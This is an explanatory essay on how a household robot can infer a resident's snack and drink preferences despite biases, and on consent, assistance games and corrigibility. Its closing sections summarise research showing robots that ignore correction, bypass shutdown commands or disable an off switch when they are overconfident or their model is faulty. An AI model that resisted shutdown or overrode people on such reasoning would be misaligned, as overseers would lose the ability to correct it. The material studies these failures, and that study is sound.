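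P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

Here h is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The weights depend on the situation s, so the same person can plan further ahead in some situations than in others.

Unlike Banerjee and colleagues, Kim and colleagues used data from real people. In one game, 52 participants crossed a busy road, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a motorway. The researchers tested the method on maps and traffic left out of the training. The table shows how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took.

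| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary therefore improved the predictions, but directly imitating people's actions still worked better, although imitation gives no account of what people value.

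It's less clear that the method improved the inferred rewards. Its rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better in the crossing game and about as well in the driving game. The researchers had no independent measure of what participants valued, so they couldn't check whether the differences were improvements.

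There is only weak evidence that the estimates of foresight were related to participants' personalities. Participants with higher anxiety scores had less variable foresight, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation weakened to −0.23 after allowing for performance in the game, and could then have been due to chance. In the driving game, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when they were close to another car, but repeated training runs gave inconsistent estimates of that change. A robot shouldn't conclude from one such estimate that a resident plans less far ahead in the evenings.

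### A person who is still learning what they like

All of these models assume that the person already knows how much they will enjoy each option. But someone who has just bought a coffee machine may drink coffee on several evenings to find out whether they like it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user of a film service tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most.

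This matters over months because people often do most of their trying out at the start of the record. The resident drank coffee on 9 of the first 30 evenings and water on 3. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, those counts put coffee ahead of water by 1.1. If the resident was trying out evening coffee and found that it kept them awake, that estimate is wrong even though their tastes haven't changed. Over the full hundred evenings, with 10 coffees and 30 waters, water is ahead by 1.1. Over the last 70 alone, with 1 coffee and 27 waters, it is ahead by 3.3. If the later pattern continued for 1,000 evenings, water's lead over the full record would still be only 2.8.

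Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can eventually learn from two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss from not choosing the best option approaches zero. The observer can identify this person's favourite by assuming it is whatever they chose last. The total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds the person's own by at most a small constant. But the observer may never learn how the other options compare. Someone who drinks tea every evening could like all drinks equally or dislike everything except tea, and would have no regret in either case.

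The other learner is noisily rational and acts on reward estimates that become accurate over time. This person still occasionally chooses the less attractive options, and how often they do so shows how much they value them. The observer can use the choice frequencies from the whole record, as in the coffee calculation. If the person learns quickly enough, the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record and the average error approaches zero. The observer has to know β, and the guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely chooses. The results are theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that noisy rationality is not a model of exploration.

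A robot could reduce the influence of early choices by gradually forgetting them, but it would also lose the evidence in how the person's behaviour changed. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons, one that usually produces an apple and another that usually produces a banana. If the buttons become so unreliable that each fruit is equally likely from either one, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, and an observer can't infer which fruit they like from their choices. But a person who is still learning tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other, so an observer who also sees the outcomes can infer the preference. Similarly, if the resident avoids coffee after each bad night, the robot can learn more from that pattern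 than from the number of coffees alone.

Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer is wrong about whether a person is still learning. Simulated people moved around a slippery grid, and the observer considered 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer who treated a learner as an experienced person gave the true rewards a probability barely above 4%. The earliest attempts were the most misleading. Treating an experienced person as a learner was about as bad.

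An observer who knew that the person was learning but had some details of the learning rule wrong usually did much better. In one case, the observer gave the true rewards a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it might have assumed. This suggests that a robot may need only a roughly correct model of how a resident learns. However, the test used only simulated people and closely related learning rules, and real residents may explore in other ways.

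The robot must also distinguish learning from a change in taste. The resident may have learned that they never liked evening coffee, or they may have liked it in the first month and then stopped liking it. Both explanations predict that the resident will drink little coffee tomorrow, but only if the second is true are the first nine cups evidence of what the resident valued at the time.

### How the models compare

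The models differ in what the designer has to supply and in how they misread a bias that they don't include.

| Model | What it must assume | Data it needs | What can go wrong with another kind of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience and false beliefs (Evans and colleagues) | The form of the discounting and which beliefs may be false | A few choices can help, if delays or routes vary | It explains the behaviour as impatience, a false belief, noise or a different preference |
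| Learned planning (Shah and colleagues) | The same way of planning across similar tasks, plus near-optimality or some known rewards | Thousands of demonstrations | It can learn an unfamiliar bias, but not reliably if the bias changes between tasks |
| Limited attention (Banerjee and colleagues) | The true rewards and which features affect attention | 80 to 125 simulated drives per person in the tests | It mistakes the bias for inattention and can't correct the rewards |
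| Varying foresight (Kim and colleagues) | One reward function and a list of planning distances | Detailed records of many rounds of a task | It adjusts the foresight or the rewards to fit |
| Learning one's own tastes (Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Giles and Chan) | How the person learns, and that their choices improve | A long record, and for Giles and Chan's method also the order of choices and their outcomes | It mistakes a lasting bias for a preference the person has discovered |

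Suppose the resident's real bias is reaching for the crisps without thinking. A model of impatience might correctly infer that they prefer fruit, but it would wrongly predict that they choose quick rewards elsewhere, such as instant coffee over a pot of tea. A model of inattention would wrongly predict that they choose fruit whenever they notice it. A model of learning could make the most serious mistake, inferring from months of eating crisps that the resident had tried both snacks and settled on the one they liked more.

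Including every bias in one model would avoid the need to choose between them, but the model could not identify which bias was affecting the resident from the choices made on evenings when the packet was beside the chair. A pull of 1.85, an attentional bias of −2.16 and impatience with k = 1 can each lead a resident who prefers fruit to choose crisps on 70% of evenings, and so can many mixtures of the three.

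## Tests that tell a bias from a preference

To find out why the resident eats crisps, the robot has to change something and see whether their choices change with it.

What a test should change depends on what would count as a mistake. A choice might depend on something irrelevant, rest on a false belief, be one the person would reject on reflection, or be a habit that no longer serves its purpose. Each possibility suggests a test, but after any of these tests someone could still deny that the choice was a mistake.

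### Swapping the snacks

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) uses the term *ancillary condition* for a feature of a choice that may affect what people do but shouldn't count when someone else judges what is good for them. Examples include the order of the options, a prominent default, and an arbitrary number the person has just seen. A snack's position is plausibly another.

To test for this bias, the robot can put the fruit beside the chair and the crisps in the kitchen. If the resident values crisps above fruit by 0.85 and has no bias, they will still eat crisps on 70% of evenings. If they value fruit above crisps by 1 and feel a pull of 1.85 towards whatever is in view, the pull now adds to their preference for fruit, making a total of 2.85, and they will eat crisps on only 5% of evenings.

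Each evening of fruit multiplies the odds in favour of the pull by about 3.2, and each evening of crisps divides them by about 13. If the pull is real, the robot will typically move from even odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of it in five evenings. If the resident simply prefers crisps, the odds will typically reach 100 to 1 against the pull in three or four evenings. A test that hid the packet in a cupboard would take about twelve evenings, because the chance of the resident choosing crisps would fall only to 27%.

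The original record gave only the sum of the preference for crisps and the pull, u + b = 0.85. The swap adds their difference,

u − b = −2.85

so u = −1 and b = 1.85. This assumes that both snacks exert the same pull. If crisps are more tempting to look at than fruit, there are three unknowns, and the robot needs a third arrangement, such as both snacks out of sight. It also needs far more than five evenings to measure u. Five are enough only to choose between two explanations with exact predictions.

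The robot should toss a coin each afternoon to decide which snack goes beside the chair. The new arrangement is then unlikely to keep coinciding with something else, the way the cupboard coincided with the guests.

### When the position is part of the choice

Perhaps the resident dislikes getting up and opening a drawer. Suppose they value fruit above crisps by 1, feel no pull, and lose 1.85 by walking to the kitchen. They will eat crisps on 70% of evenings before the swap and 5% after it, exactly as if they felt the pull, but they are making no mistake. The swap shows that their choices depend on placement, but calling that dependence a bias requires a further premise.

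A different arrangement can distinguish a dislike of walking from the pull of seeing the crisps. The robot puts the fruit in a closed box beside the chair, tells the resident it is there, and leaves the open packet of crisps next to it. Neither snack now requires a walk, but only the crisps are in view. The resident who dislikes walking will eat crisps on 27% of evenings, and the one who feels the pull will still eat them on 70%.

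Someone could still claim that the resident enjoys crisps more when the crisps are in sight. Bernheim and Rangel accept that we could treat almost any feature of a choice as part of the option itself. But if we always did so, no option would ever appear in two different choices, and we could learn very little from past choices about what to do next.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of a choice would stay the same if someone else made the decision. If a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one, the colour means the same whoever chooses, so the planner can sensibly ask which the person would pick. Circumstances of choosing, such as effort and temptation, can change with the chooser. When the robot brings the snack, the resident has no walk to avoid and no packet to resist, so the relevant ranking leaves both out and puts fruit first, whether the resident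 had passed it over because of the walk or the packet. They add that other people may reasonably classify features differently.

Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule for cases where choices conflict. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that any ranking that draws more distinctions overrules some choice the person makes.

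This caution means that the rule often gives no answer. The resident mostly takes crisps in one arrangement and fruit in the other, so neither snack is unambiguously chosen over the other. Taken literally, the rule would also fail for anyone who slips occasionally, so a robot would have to replace "never" with something like "less often in every arrangement". With that change, the rule can identify preferences stronger than the pull. If the resident valued fruit above crisps by 3, they would choose fruit on 76% of evenings with the crisps beside the chair and on 99% with the fruit there. The robot could conclude that they prefer fruit without deciding whether the pull is a bias.

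Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to discard choices made in conditions that confuse or manipulate the person, as long as the analyst can justify it. In the snack example, the robot's conclusion would depend on which evenings it could justify discarding. It would conclude that the resident prefers fruit if it discarded the evenings with crisps beside the chair, and crisps if it discarded the evenings with fruit there.

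### Supplying a missing fact

False beliefs are less controversial, since few people would defend a choice once they learned that it rested on one. Suppose that on 59 evenings in a hundred the resident thinks the fruit has run out, because they don't know that the robot refills the bowl every afternoon. If they otherwise prefer fruit by 1, they again eat crisps on 70% of evenings. If the robot mentions each evening that the bowl is full, that share should fall to 27%. If the resident instead eats crisps because they prefer them or feel the pull, the news should make no difference.

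A strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 provided a much larger test of this kind. It closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time, so many commuters had to find another route. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records from 19 January to 15 February. They followed people who travelled during the morning rush on all 18 non-strike working days in that period, and checked whether these commuters went back to their old routes once the stations reopened.

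Some commuters never returned to their old routes, although their new ones had been available all along. The researchers infer that these commuters had not been taking the best route for them. A robot that had watched them take the old route every morning for a year would have had strong but misleading evidence that they preferred it.

The lasting changes were larger in areas where the Underground map is more distorted, which suggests that missing information was part of the cause. The map shows how stations connect but is a poor guide to distance. One estimate cited in the paper puts the correlation between distances on the map and real distances at only 0.22. The researchers also argue that habit is unlikely to explain why people kept their new routes, because two days is too short for a new habit to form.

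But it can be sensible to settle for a good enough route without looking for a better one, because trying new routes takes time and sometimes makes people late. Larcom and colleagues conclude that these drawbacks alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour. Even so, forcing people to search is a blunt way to inform them. According to the University of Cambridge, only a small fraction of commuters found a better route, while the strike inconvenienced many more. The estimated net benefit comes from the total time that small fraction would save in the long run.

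A household robot can usually tell the resident what they don't know, although some facts are easier to learn by experience. A commuter has to try a line to find out how crowded it feels, and a resident may need to taste the new pears. The robot should also be careful about which facts it shares. If it reads out the calories in a packet of crisps at nine every evening and the resident switches to fruit, it may have corrected a false belief or made them feel guilty.

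### Choosing in advance

Someone who knows all the facts can still do what they would advise themselves against. To test for this, the robot can ask for a decision before the temptation arises, for example by offering at lunchtime to put the packet away for the evening. The resident then chooses between *menus*, the sets of options they will have later.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies what such choices can reveal, using a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer. Each item x has a commitment utility c(x), which is what it is worth when nothing else is available, and a temptation utility t(x). When the time comes, the person picks the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). The value of having a menu A is

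U(A) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where both maximums are over the items in A. The second term is a penalty for having something tempting within reach.

The table applies this to four residents. For those who prefer fruit, fruit has a commitment utility of 1 and crisps 0, and for the one who prefers crisps, crisps have 0.85 and fruit 0. Crisps have a temptation utility of 1.85 for the resident who gives in, 0.6 for the one who resists, and 0 for the other two. Fruit has a temptation utility of 0 for all four.

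| Resident | Only fruit | Only crisps | Both | What they eat when both are there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers fruit, gives in | 1 | 0 | 0 | Crisps |
| Prefers crisps | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Crisps |
| Prefers fruit, resists | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Fruit |
| Prefers fruit, not tempted | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fruit |

A robot that sees only what people eat can't distinguish the first two residents, but their menu choices differ because the first would pay to have the packet removed and the second would object. The last two both eat fruit, but the one who has to resist the crisps would still be happier without them in the room.

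Milli proves that this problem arises for any record of what someone consumes. Another pair of utilities always fits the record equally well but ranks the items in the opposite order of commitment utility. The proof reverses the commitment utilities and adjusts the temptation utilities to keep the sums the same, just as different values of u and b gave the same snack record.

Menu choices remove this ambiguity with few questions. To find out which of two snacks is more tempting and which the resident would eat, the robot only has to ask whether they would rather be offered each snack alone or both together. Ten snacks make 1,023 possible menus, but the value of a menu depends only on the item the resident would pick and the most tempting item in it, so there are at most 55 values to rank.

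These results hold only if the resident foresees the temptation. A naive planner, who expects to choose fruit at nine, has no reason to accept the robot's offer, so refusing it is weak evidence that the crisps don't tempt them. The resident may also refuse because they don't know what they will feel like eating. The model can't represent this, because it never ranks having both snacks above having either one alone. If the resident does, the robot should conclude that the model doesn't fit them.

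Milli's analysis is theoretical and assumes that people answer without error, though it cites evidence that real people use commitments to eat more healthily, save money, avoid procrastination and smoke less. But accepting a commitment doesn't prove that the later choice would have been a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel describe a dispute over a person who chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because they think self-control is less likely to lapse at a distance, while others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it beforehand. Choices alone can't settle this. Asking the resident the next morning doesn't settle it either, because the resident is then also judging the crisps from a distance.

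### How the wording changes the answer

The robot could instead ask the resident which snack they prefer, but the answer may depend on how it asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. They taught every participant the same scoring rules, then had them compare pairs of short routes. The shared rules let the researchers check the answers against different ways of judging a route.

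One group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its answers fitted the points scored along each path slightly better than the first group's did. The difference was statistically significant. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Its answers moved towards judging how close each path came to the best possible play, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

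In a second version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about both the points scored and where the vehicle ended up. The question had no significant effect on whether they did so, but it significantly shifted them towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Each group had only nine or ten people, so the study is weak evidence about how large such effects are. Still, it gives a reason not to rely on a single question. "Which do you like more?", "Which do you want tonight?" and "Which would be the better choice?" might get three different answers from a resident whose tastes never changed. The robot can vary the wording, as it varies the position of a snack, and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

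### Checking for a habit

A resident may also reach for the packet out of habit, without weighing anything up. A habit can continue even after its result has lost its value, so researchers test for habits with *outcome devaluation*. In a typical laboratory test, an animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, often by letting the animal eat as much as it wants, and checks whether it keeps pressing. Pressing brings no food during the check, so the animal can't learn anything new from the result. If it presses as much as before, it is probably acting out of habit.

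At home, the robot could compare ordinary evenings with evenings when the resident has already eaten plenty of crisps at a party. Suppose eating those crisps lowers the value of more crisps by 2. If the resident usually prefers crisps by 0.85, they will eat them on only 24% of such evenings. If they prefer fruit by 1 but reach beside the chair without thinking on 59% of evenings, they will still eat crisps on 61%.

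Devaluation doesn't separate every bias from a preference. A resident who feels the pull still compares the two snacks, so they too will eat crisps on 24% of evenings after the party. The table gives the chance of crisps under five explanations, assuming the resident always eats one snack or the other.

| Explanation | Usual places | Snacks swapped | Fruit in a closed box by the chair | Told the bowl is full | Already full of crisps |
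|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers crisps | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| Prefers fruit, pulled by what is in view | 70% | 5% | 70% | 70% | 24% |
| Prefers fruit, dislikes getting up | 70% | 5% | 27% | 70% | 24% |
| Prefers fruit, thinks the bowl is often empty | 70% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 61% |
| Prefers fruit, reaches beside the chair by habit | 70% | 11% | 70% | 70% | 61% |

No two rows are the same, so the robot could in principle identify the right explanation, provided that it is one of the five. But some of the differences are too small to be useful. The robot would need more than six months of evenings with the snacks swapped to reach odds of 100 to 1 between the pull and the habit. About 15 evenings after a party would be enough, but few residents go to that many parties with crisps.

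If the resident keeps eating crisps after the party, the robot also has to check that the resident had actually stopped wanting them. It could offer some on a plate and see whether the resident wants them. Even if the resident is eating from habit, that may not be a mistake. Reaching for the same snack every night saves them from thinking about it, and they may not mind occasionally eating a handful of crisps they don't want.

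### Biases that a test can miss

In all these examples, the bias affects how the resident chooses, but a bias can also affect what they learn from the results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who repeatedly chooses between options, sees whether each choice turns out well, and gradually comes to favour the options that seem to succeed. The observer sees the choices but not the results. The paper examines when the observer can tell whether the person perceives those results accurately.

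One type of bias is *static*, meaning that the person misperceives results at a fixed rate whatever they already believe. If μ is an option's true success rate, u is the chance that the person recognises a success, and v is the chance that they mistake a failure for a success, then the success rate they perceive is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose fruit leaves the resident satisfied on 80% of evenings, but they overlook half of these successes and never mistake a failure for a success. They will learn as if fruit succeeded only 40% of the time. Someone who perceives every outcome accurately, but is satisfied by fruit only 40% of the time, will behave the same way. If the two people also match on every other option, an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart. In simulations of this kind of bias, no method the researchers tried did better than a coin toss.

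The other type is *confirmation bias*, in which the more a person believes in an option, the more likely they are to overlook its failures. In the model, someone may keep choosing an inferior option forever, because by the time it fails they are too confident to notice. In one simulation with 1,000 rounds, biased people lost 17 times as much as unbiased people by not choosing the best option.

That confidence also makes the bias detectable. If the observer makes the favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, but a person with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The table shows what Biechy and colleagues prove.

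| Type of bias | Watching choices | Making an option fail repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Can't reveal it | Can't reveal it if the person never mistakes a failure for a success; otherwise unknown |
| Confirmation | Unknown | Can reveal it if the person is already confident enough |

A forced failure doesn't reveal the static bias because people with the bias perceive the failure as correctly as people without it. The resident who overlooks half of fruit's successes would recognise a bad pear as readily as anyone else. A run of excellent pears might reveal more, because that resident would notice only half of them, but the paper's theorems are about forced failures.

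In the simulations, the observer could separate people with confirmation bias from unbiased people almost completely in 16 rounds by dictating which option they chose. Letting people choose freely and interfering only when they picked the option under test took 27 rounds, but caused unbiased people an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1. Biechy and colleagues think that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real use. They also point out that their simulated people had no habits or changing goals, and that finding a bias doesn't by itself make anyone better off.

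### Whether there is a preference underneath

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject an assumption we have made so far, that the resident has a preference between fruit and crisps which a good enough test would uncover. They argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover the inner agent's preferences by removing the shell's mistakes. But psychology gives us no reason to expect consistent preferences underneath. Even someone with perfect information, attention and self-control might want crisps more when crisps are in view, and there would be no error in their reasoning to correct.

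If this is right, the value u = −1 may be an artifact of the model and not a preference the resident has. The formula includes a parameter for a preference that doesn't depend on position, so fitting it to the choices will produce a number for that parameter even if the resident has no such preference.

One reply is to do without inner preferences. Bernheim and Rangel base their rule on choices alone, and argue that choices can guide us because they are the person's own, even if they don't reflect a deeper objective. Bernheim later defended this approach by arguing that defining welfare as well-being raises serious conceptual difficulties. This avoids the objection, but the rule gives little guidance when a person's choices conflict. For example, if the resident takes whichever snack is nearer, the rule does little to help decide which snack the robot should put nearer.

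Another reply is that any stable preference should show up in more than one test. The swap implies that the resident prefers fruit by 1. If so, they should eat crisps on 27% of evenings when both snacks are out of sight, mostly ask for fruit when they order in the morning, and rank a fruit-only menu above a crisps-only one. If these results agree, it is reasonable to call what they share a preference, whatever the resident's inner psychology. If they conflict, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's description fits this resident better, at least for snacks. Someone may have no settled view about crisps but a firm one about coffee.

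The resident can also settle part of the question. If they call the packet a temptation and ask the robot to keep it in the kitchen, the premise that wanting it is a mistake comes from them rather than the designer. They may change their mind at nine o'clock, but the robot can justify moving the packet without having to assume a rational inner agent.

### What the resident has to agree to

A robot that runs these tests is experimenting on the person it lives with. Biechy and colleagues say the robot should run them with consent, when little is at stake, and using evidence the person can check. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes. So the robot may tell the resident that the fruit bowl is full if that is true, but it may not falsely claim that the crisps have run out, or brew bad coffee for a fortnight to see whether the resident notices.

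Consent makes some of the tests harder. If the robot announces that it has moved the crisps to find out whether the resident will get up for them, the resident may get up to prove a point. The robot can reduce this problem by asking permission to rearrange the snacks on some evenings over the next month, without saying which. The resident and any regular visitors who eat from the same bowl should know what the robot is trying to learn, what it will record and how to stop the test.

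The tests also need limits that depend on what the robot is moving. Swapping two snacks means a short walk for the resident at most, but swapping two medicines could do serious harm. It would be strange for a helpful robot to fill someone up with crisps on purpose, so it should wait until they eat a lot of them at a party. The London commuters had no say in the strike that taught some of them a better route, and most of the people it disrupted gained nothing from it. The robot can instead offer the resident something new and accept a refusal.

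Finally, the resident should be able to see the robot's conclusion and dispute it. Biechy and colleagues warn that a person who seems biased may simply be right. A resident who keeps drinking coffee after three bad nights could be ignoring the evidence, or could know that the neighbours' building work was to blame. The robot has no record of the building work, so it should ask before attributing the coffee drinking to confirmation bias.

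## Deciding how to help while the question is open

At nine o'clock the robot has to decide what to do about the snack, whether or not it has finished its tests. It can follow the observed pattern and bring crisps, which the resident ate on 70% of past evenings, or act on the preference it has inferred, which may be for fruit. It can also ask, or leave the resident to fetch their own snack.

### What a question is worth

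Suppose the snack the resident prefers is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0. Asking a question subtracts 0.2, because it interrupts their evening. We assume for now that they always answer correctly. The robot's *credence* in crisps, p, is the probability it gives to the resident preferring crisps.

| What the robot does | If the resident prefers crisps | If the resident prefers fruit | Expected value |
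|---|---|---|---|
| Brings crisps | 1 | 0 | p |
| Brings fruit | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| Asks, then brings the snack they name | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leaves them to choose beside the packet | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.4p |

Asking is best when p and 1 − p are both below 0.8, which means when the robot's credence is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the resident's answers are correct only 90% of the time, asking has an expected value of 0.7 and the range shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.7. If they are correct 70% of the time, asking is never worth the interruption.

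The two robots described earlier saw the same hundred evenings, but one assigned a 90% probability to the resident preferring crisps and the other 40%, because their designers disagreed about how common the pull towards visible snacks is. The first robot brings crisps without asking, and the second asks first. The designer's assumption therefore affects whether the resident gets a say, as well as which snack they get.

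The range also depends on what is at stake. If the wrong snack gave the resident a bad night and was worth −4, a robot that gets reliable answers should ask unless it is at least 96% sure. It should also ask more readily if one answer will serve for many evenings. Spread over 30 evenings, the 0.2 lost by asking is less than 0.01 an evening, so a reliable answer is worth getting unless the robot is more than about 99% sure. But if the answers are right only 90% of the time, a robot that is more than 90% sure gains nothing by asking, even if asking loses nothing, because it would bring the same snack whatever the resident said.

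In this table, leaving the resident to choose is never better than bringing the likelier snack. It can still be the best option if the resident values choosing for themselves, or if the robot needs a record of an evening without its help.

A robot that is falsely certain because its model is misspecified does not ask what the person wants. After 30 evenings, the robot that ignored the reaching put the odds at 163,000 to 1 in favour of crisps. It calculated that asking would improve the resident's payoff by about 0.000006, before subtracting the 0.2 penalty for the question. With these payoffs, it would have stopped asking as soon as crisps led by two evenings, typically within the first week.

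Forcing the robot to ask once a month would not be enough. If it treated the resident's answers as 90% reliable, one answer of "fruit" would divide its odds on crisps by nine, leaving them at 18,000 to 1. It would need six such answers, each counted as independent evidence, before it favoured fruit. The designer could instead have the robot treat a surprising answer as a sign that its choice model is wrong, and become less certain.

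### Assistance games

The snack decision is a small example of an *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward for the person. It asks, watches or waits whenever the expected benefit of the information exceeds the reward given up to get it, so it needs no separate rule for doing these things.

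The person can also choose actions partly to inform the robot. This helps because a robot can infer only so much from someone who acts as if nobody were watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this limit appears whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. Suppose a resident who wants only tea always takes tea, while one who would be equally happy with tea or coffee takes each half the time. If both kinds of resident are equally likely at first, seeing the resident take tea raises the probability that they want only tea to just two thirds, however rational they are, whereas hearing them add "not coffee" would settle the question.

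### Why uncertainty gives a robot reason to accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to work out when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot has a plan but doesn't know U, the plan's exact value to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person. It can announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

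Suppose the robot is considering putting the crisps in the cupboard for the evening. This is worth 1 if the resident prefers fruit and −1 if they prefer crisps, and the robot is 70% sure that they prefer fruit. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the robot announces the plan and waits, a resident who prefers fruit lets it go ahead and one who prefers crisps stops it, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7. In general, if the person always decides correctly,

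gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from letting the person veto the plan is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the plan would help or do harm. The veto carries information about U, which a robot designed to maximize U can use. For a robot that treated its estimate of U as certain, the veto would only be an obstacle.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot learns, from 0.3 at 70% certainty to 0.01 at 99%. It never falls below zero if the resident makes no mistakes. But if they wrongly allow or stop the plan 10% of the time, the robot does better to act without waiting once it is more than 90% sure. Five evenings with the snacks swapped could bring it to 99%, after which it would put the packet away without asking.

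For a person whose mistakes are noisily rational, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the condition exactly. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on what the plan is worth. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. With μ = 1, β = 1 and σ = 2, waiting is worth about 0.21 more than acting. If more observation reduces σ to 0.5 and leaves the mean unchanged, waiting is worth about 0.23 less than acting.

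Sometimes this is the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the reasoning is the same when the robot is wrong, so a robot that has spent three months misreading a resident's evening behavior will give the resident about as little control as the car gives the toddler.

The designer also can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot has other sources, such as a household robot's record of past evenings, it may have reason to disable the switch, consult them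 and then decide for itself.

### Obedience and what it costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study this loss of deference over repeated orders. At each step a person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does what it estimates the person would prefer. The researchers measure *obedience*, the probability that the robot follows the order, and *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward the person gets over what a robot that always obeys would provide.

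If a person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is right, a robot that infers preferences does at least as well as an obedient one at every step. In the long run, it follows only orders that are the best available, so its advantage over the obedient robot grows as it disobeys more often. People who make more mistakes eventually have more to gain from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

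The result changes if the robot's list of features leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the resident asks for half a cup of tea because their hands shake, and the robot describes cups only by how much tea they contain. If it assumes that each extra drop adds or subtracts the same amount of utility, the best cup is always either full or empty, so the robot brings a full one.

In simulations with ten true features, robots missing some of those features were less obedient than they should have been, and the person could be worse off than with a robot that always did as it was told. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but eventually reached the full advantage. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

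Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order for a fixed number of rounds, ten in their test. For each order, the robot works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those preferences would have led it to take the ordered action. If they often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing features, and the robot stays obedient permanently. Robots with missing features did better with this check than without it, and robots with complete models lost nothing in the long run.

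The check would catch the half-full cup, but not the mistake about the crisps. With only two snacks, some utility function explains any order, so the robot would pass the trial even if the person only ever asked for crisps because the packet was beside the chair.

### Stopping a robot whose model is wrong

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these results require the robot to have the right posterior, but people most need an off switch when something in the robot is broken. In his main example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the robot considers both equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has mistyped a sign, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

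A robot with the error is uncertain, as it should be according to the theory, but not about the thing that is wrong. It prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so no recommendation from the person can change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. The average loss is therefore 2.5, more than the 2 that the person gains from the game at best. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it.

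If the programmers make the robot obey the command automatically, the person can order the safe action, shut the robot down if it does anything else, and expect a value of 0.9. But this works only if the robot can't bypass the point where the command takes effect, because the faulty robot will bypass it if it can. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Carey also considers compensating the robot for the reward it would have earned by continuing. It then has no strong reason to avoid the switch, but a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, is enough to make it disable the switch.

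Carey also gives a case the trial period would miss. Suppose the robot's list of drinks has one entry for coffee, covering both regular and decaffeinated. The resident orders decaffeinated every evening. The robot records "coffee" each time and explains every order perfectly, but after the trial it serves regular coffee.

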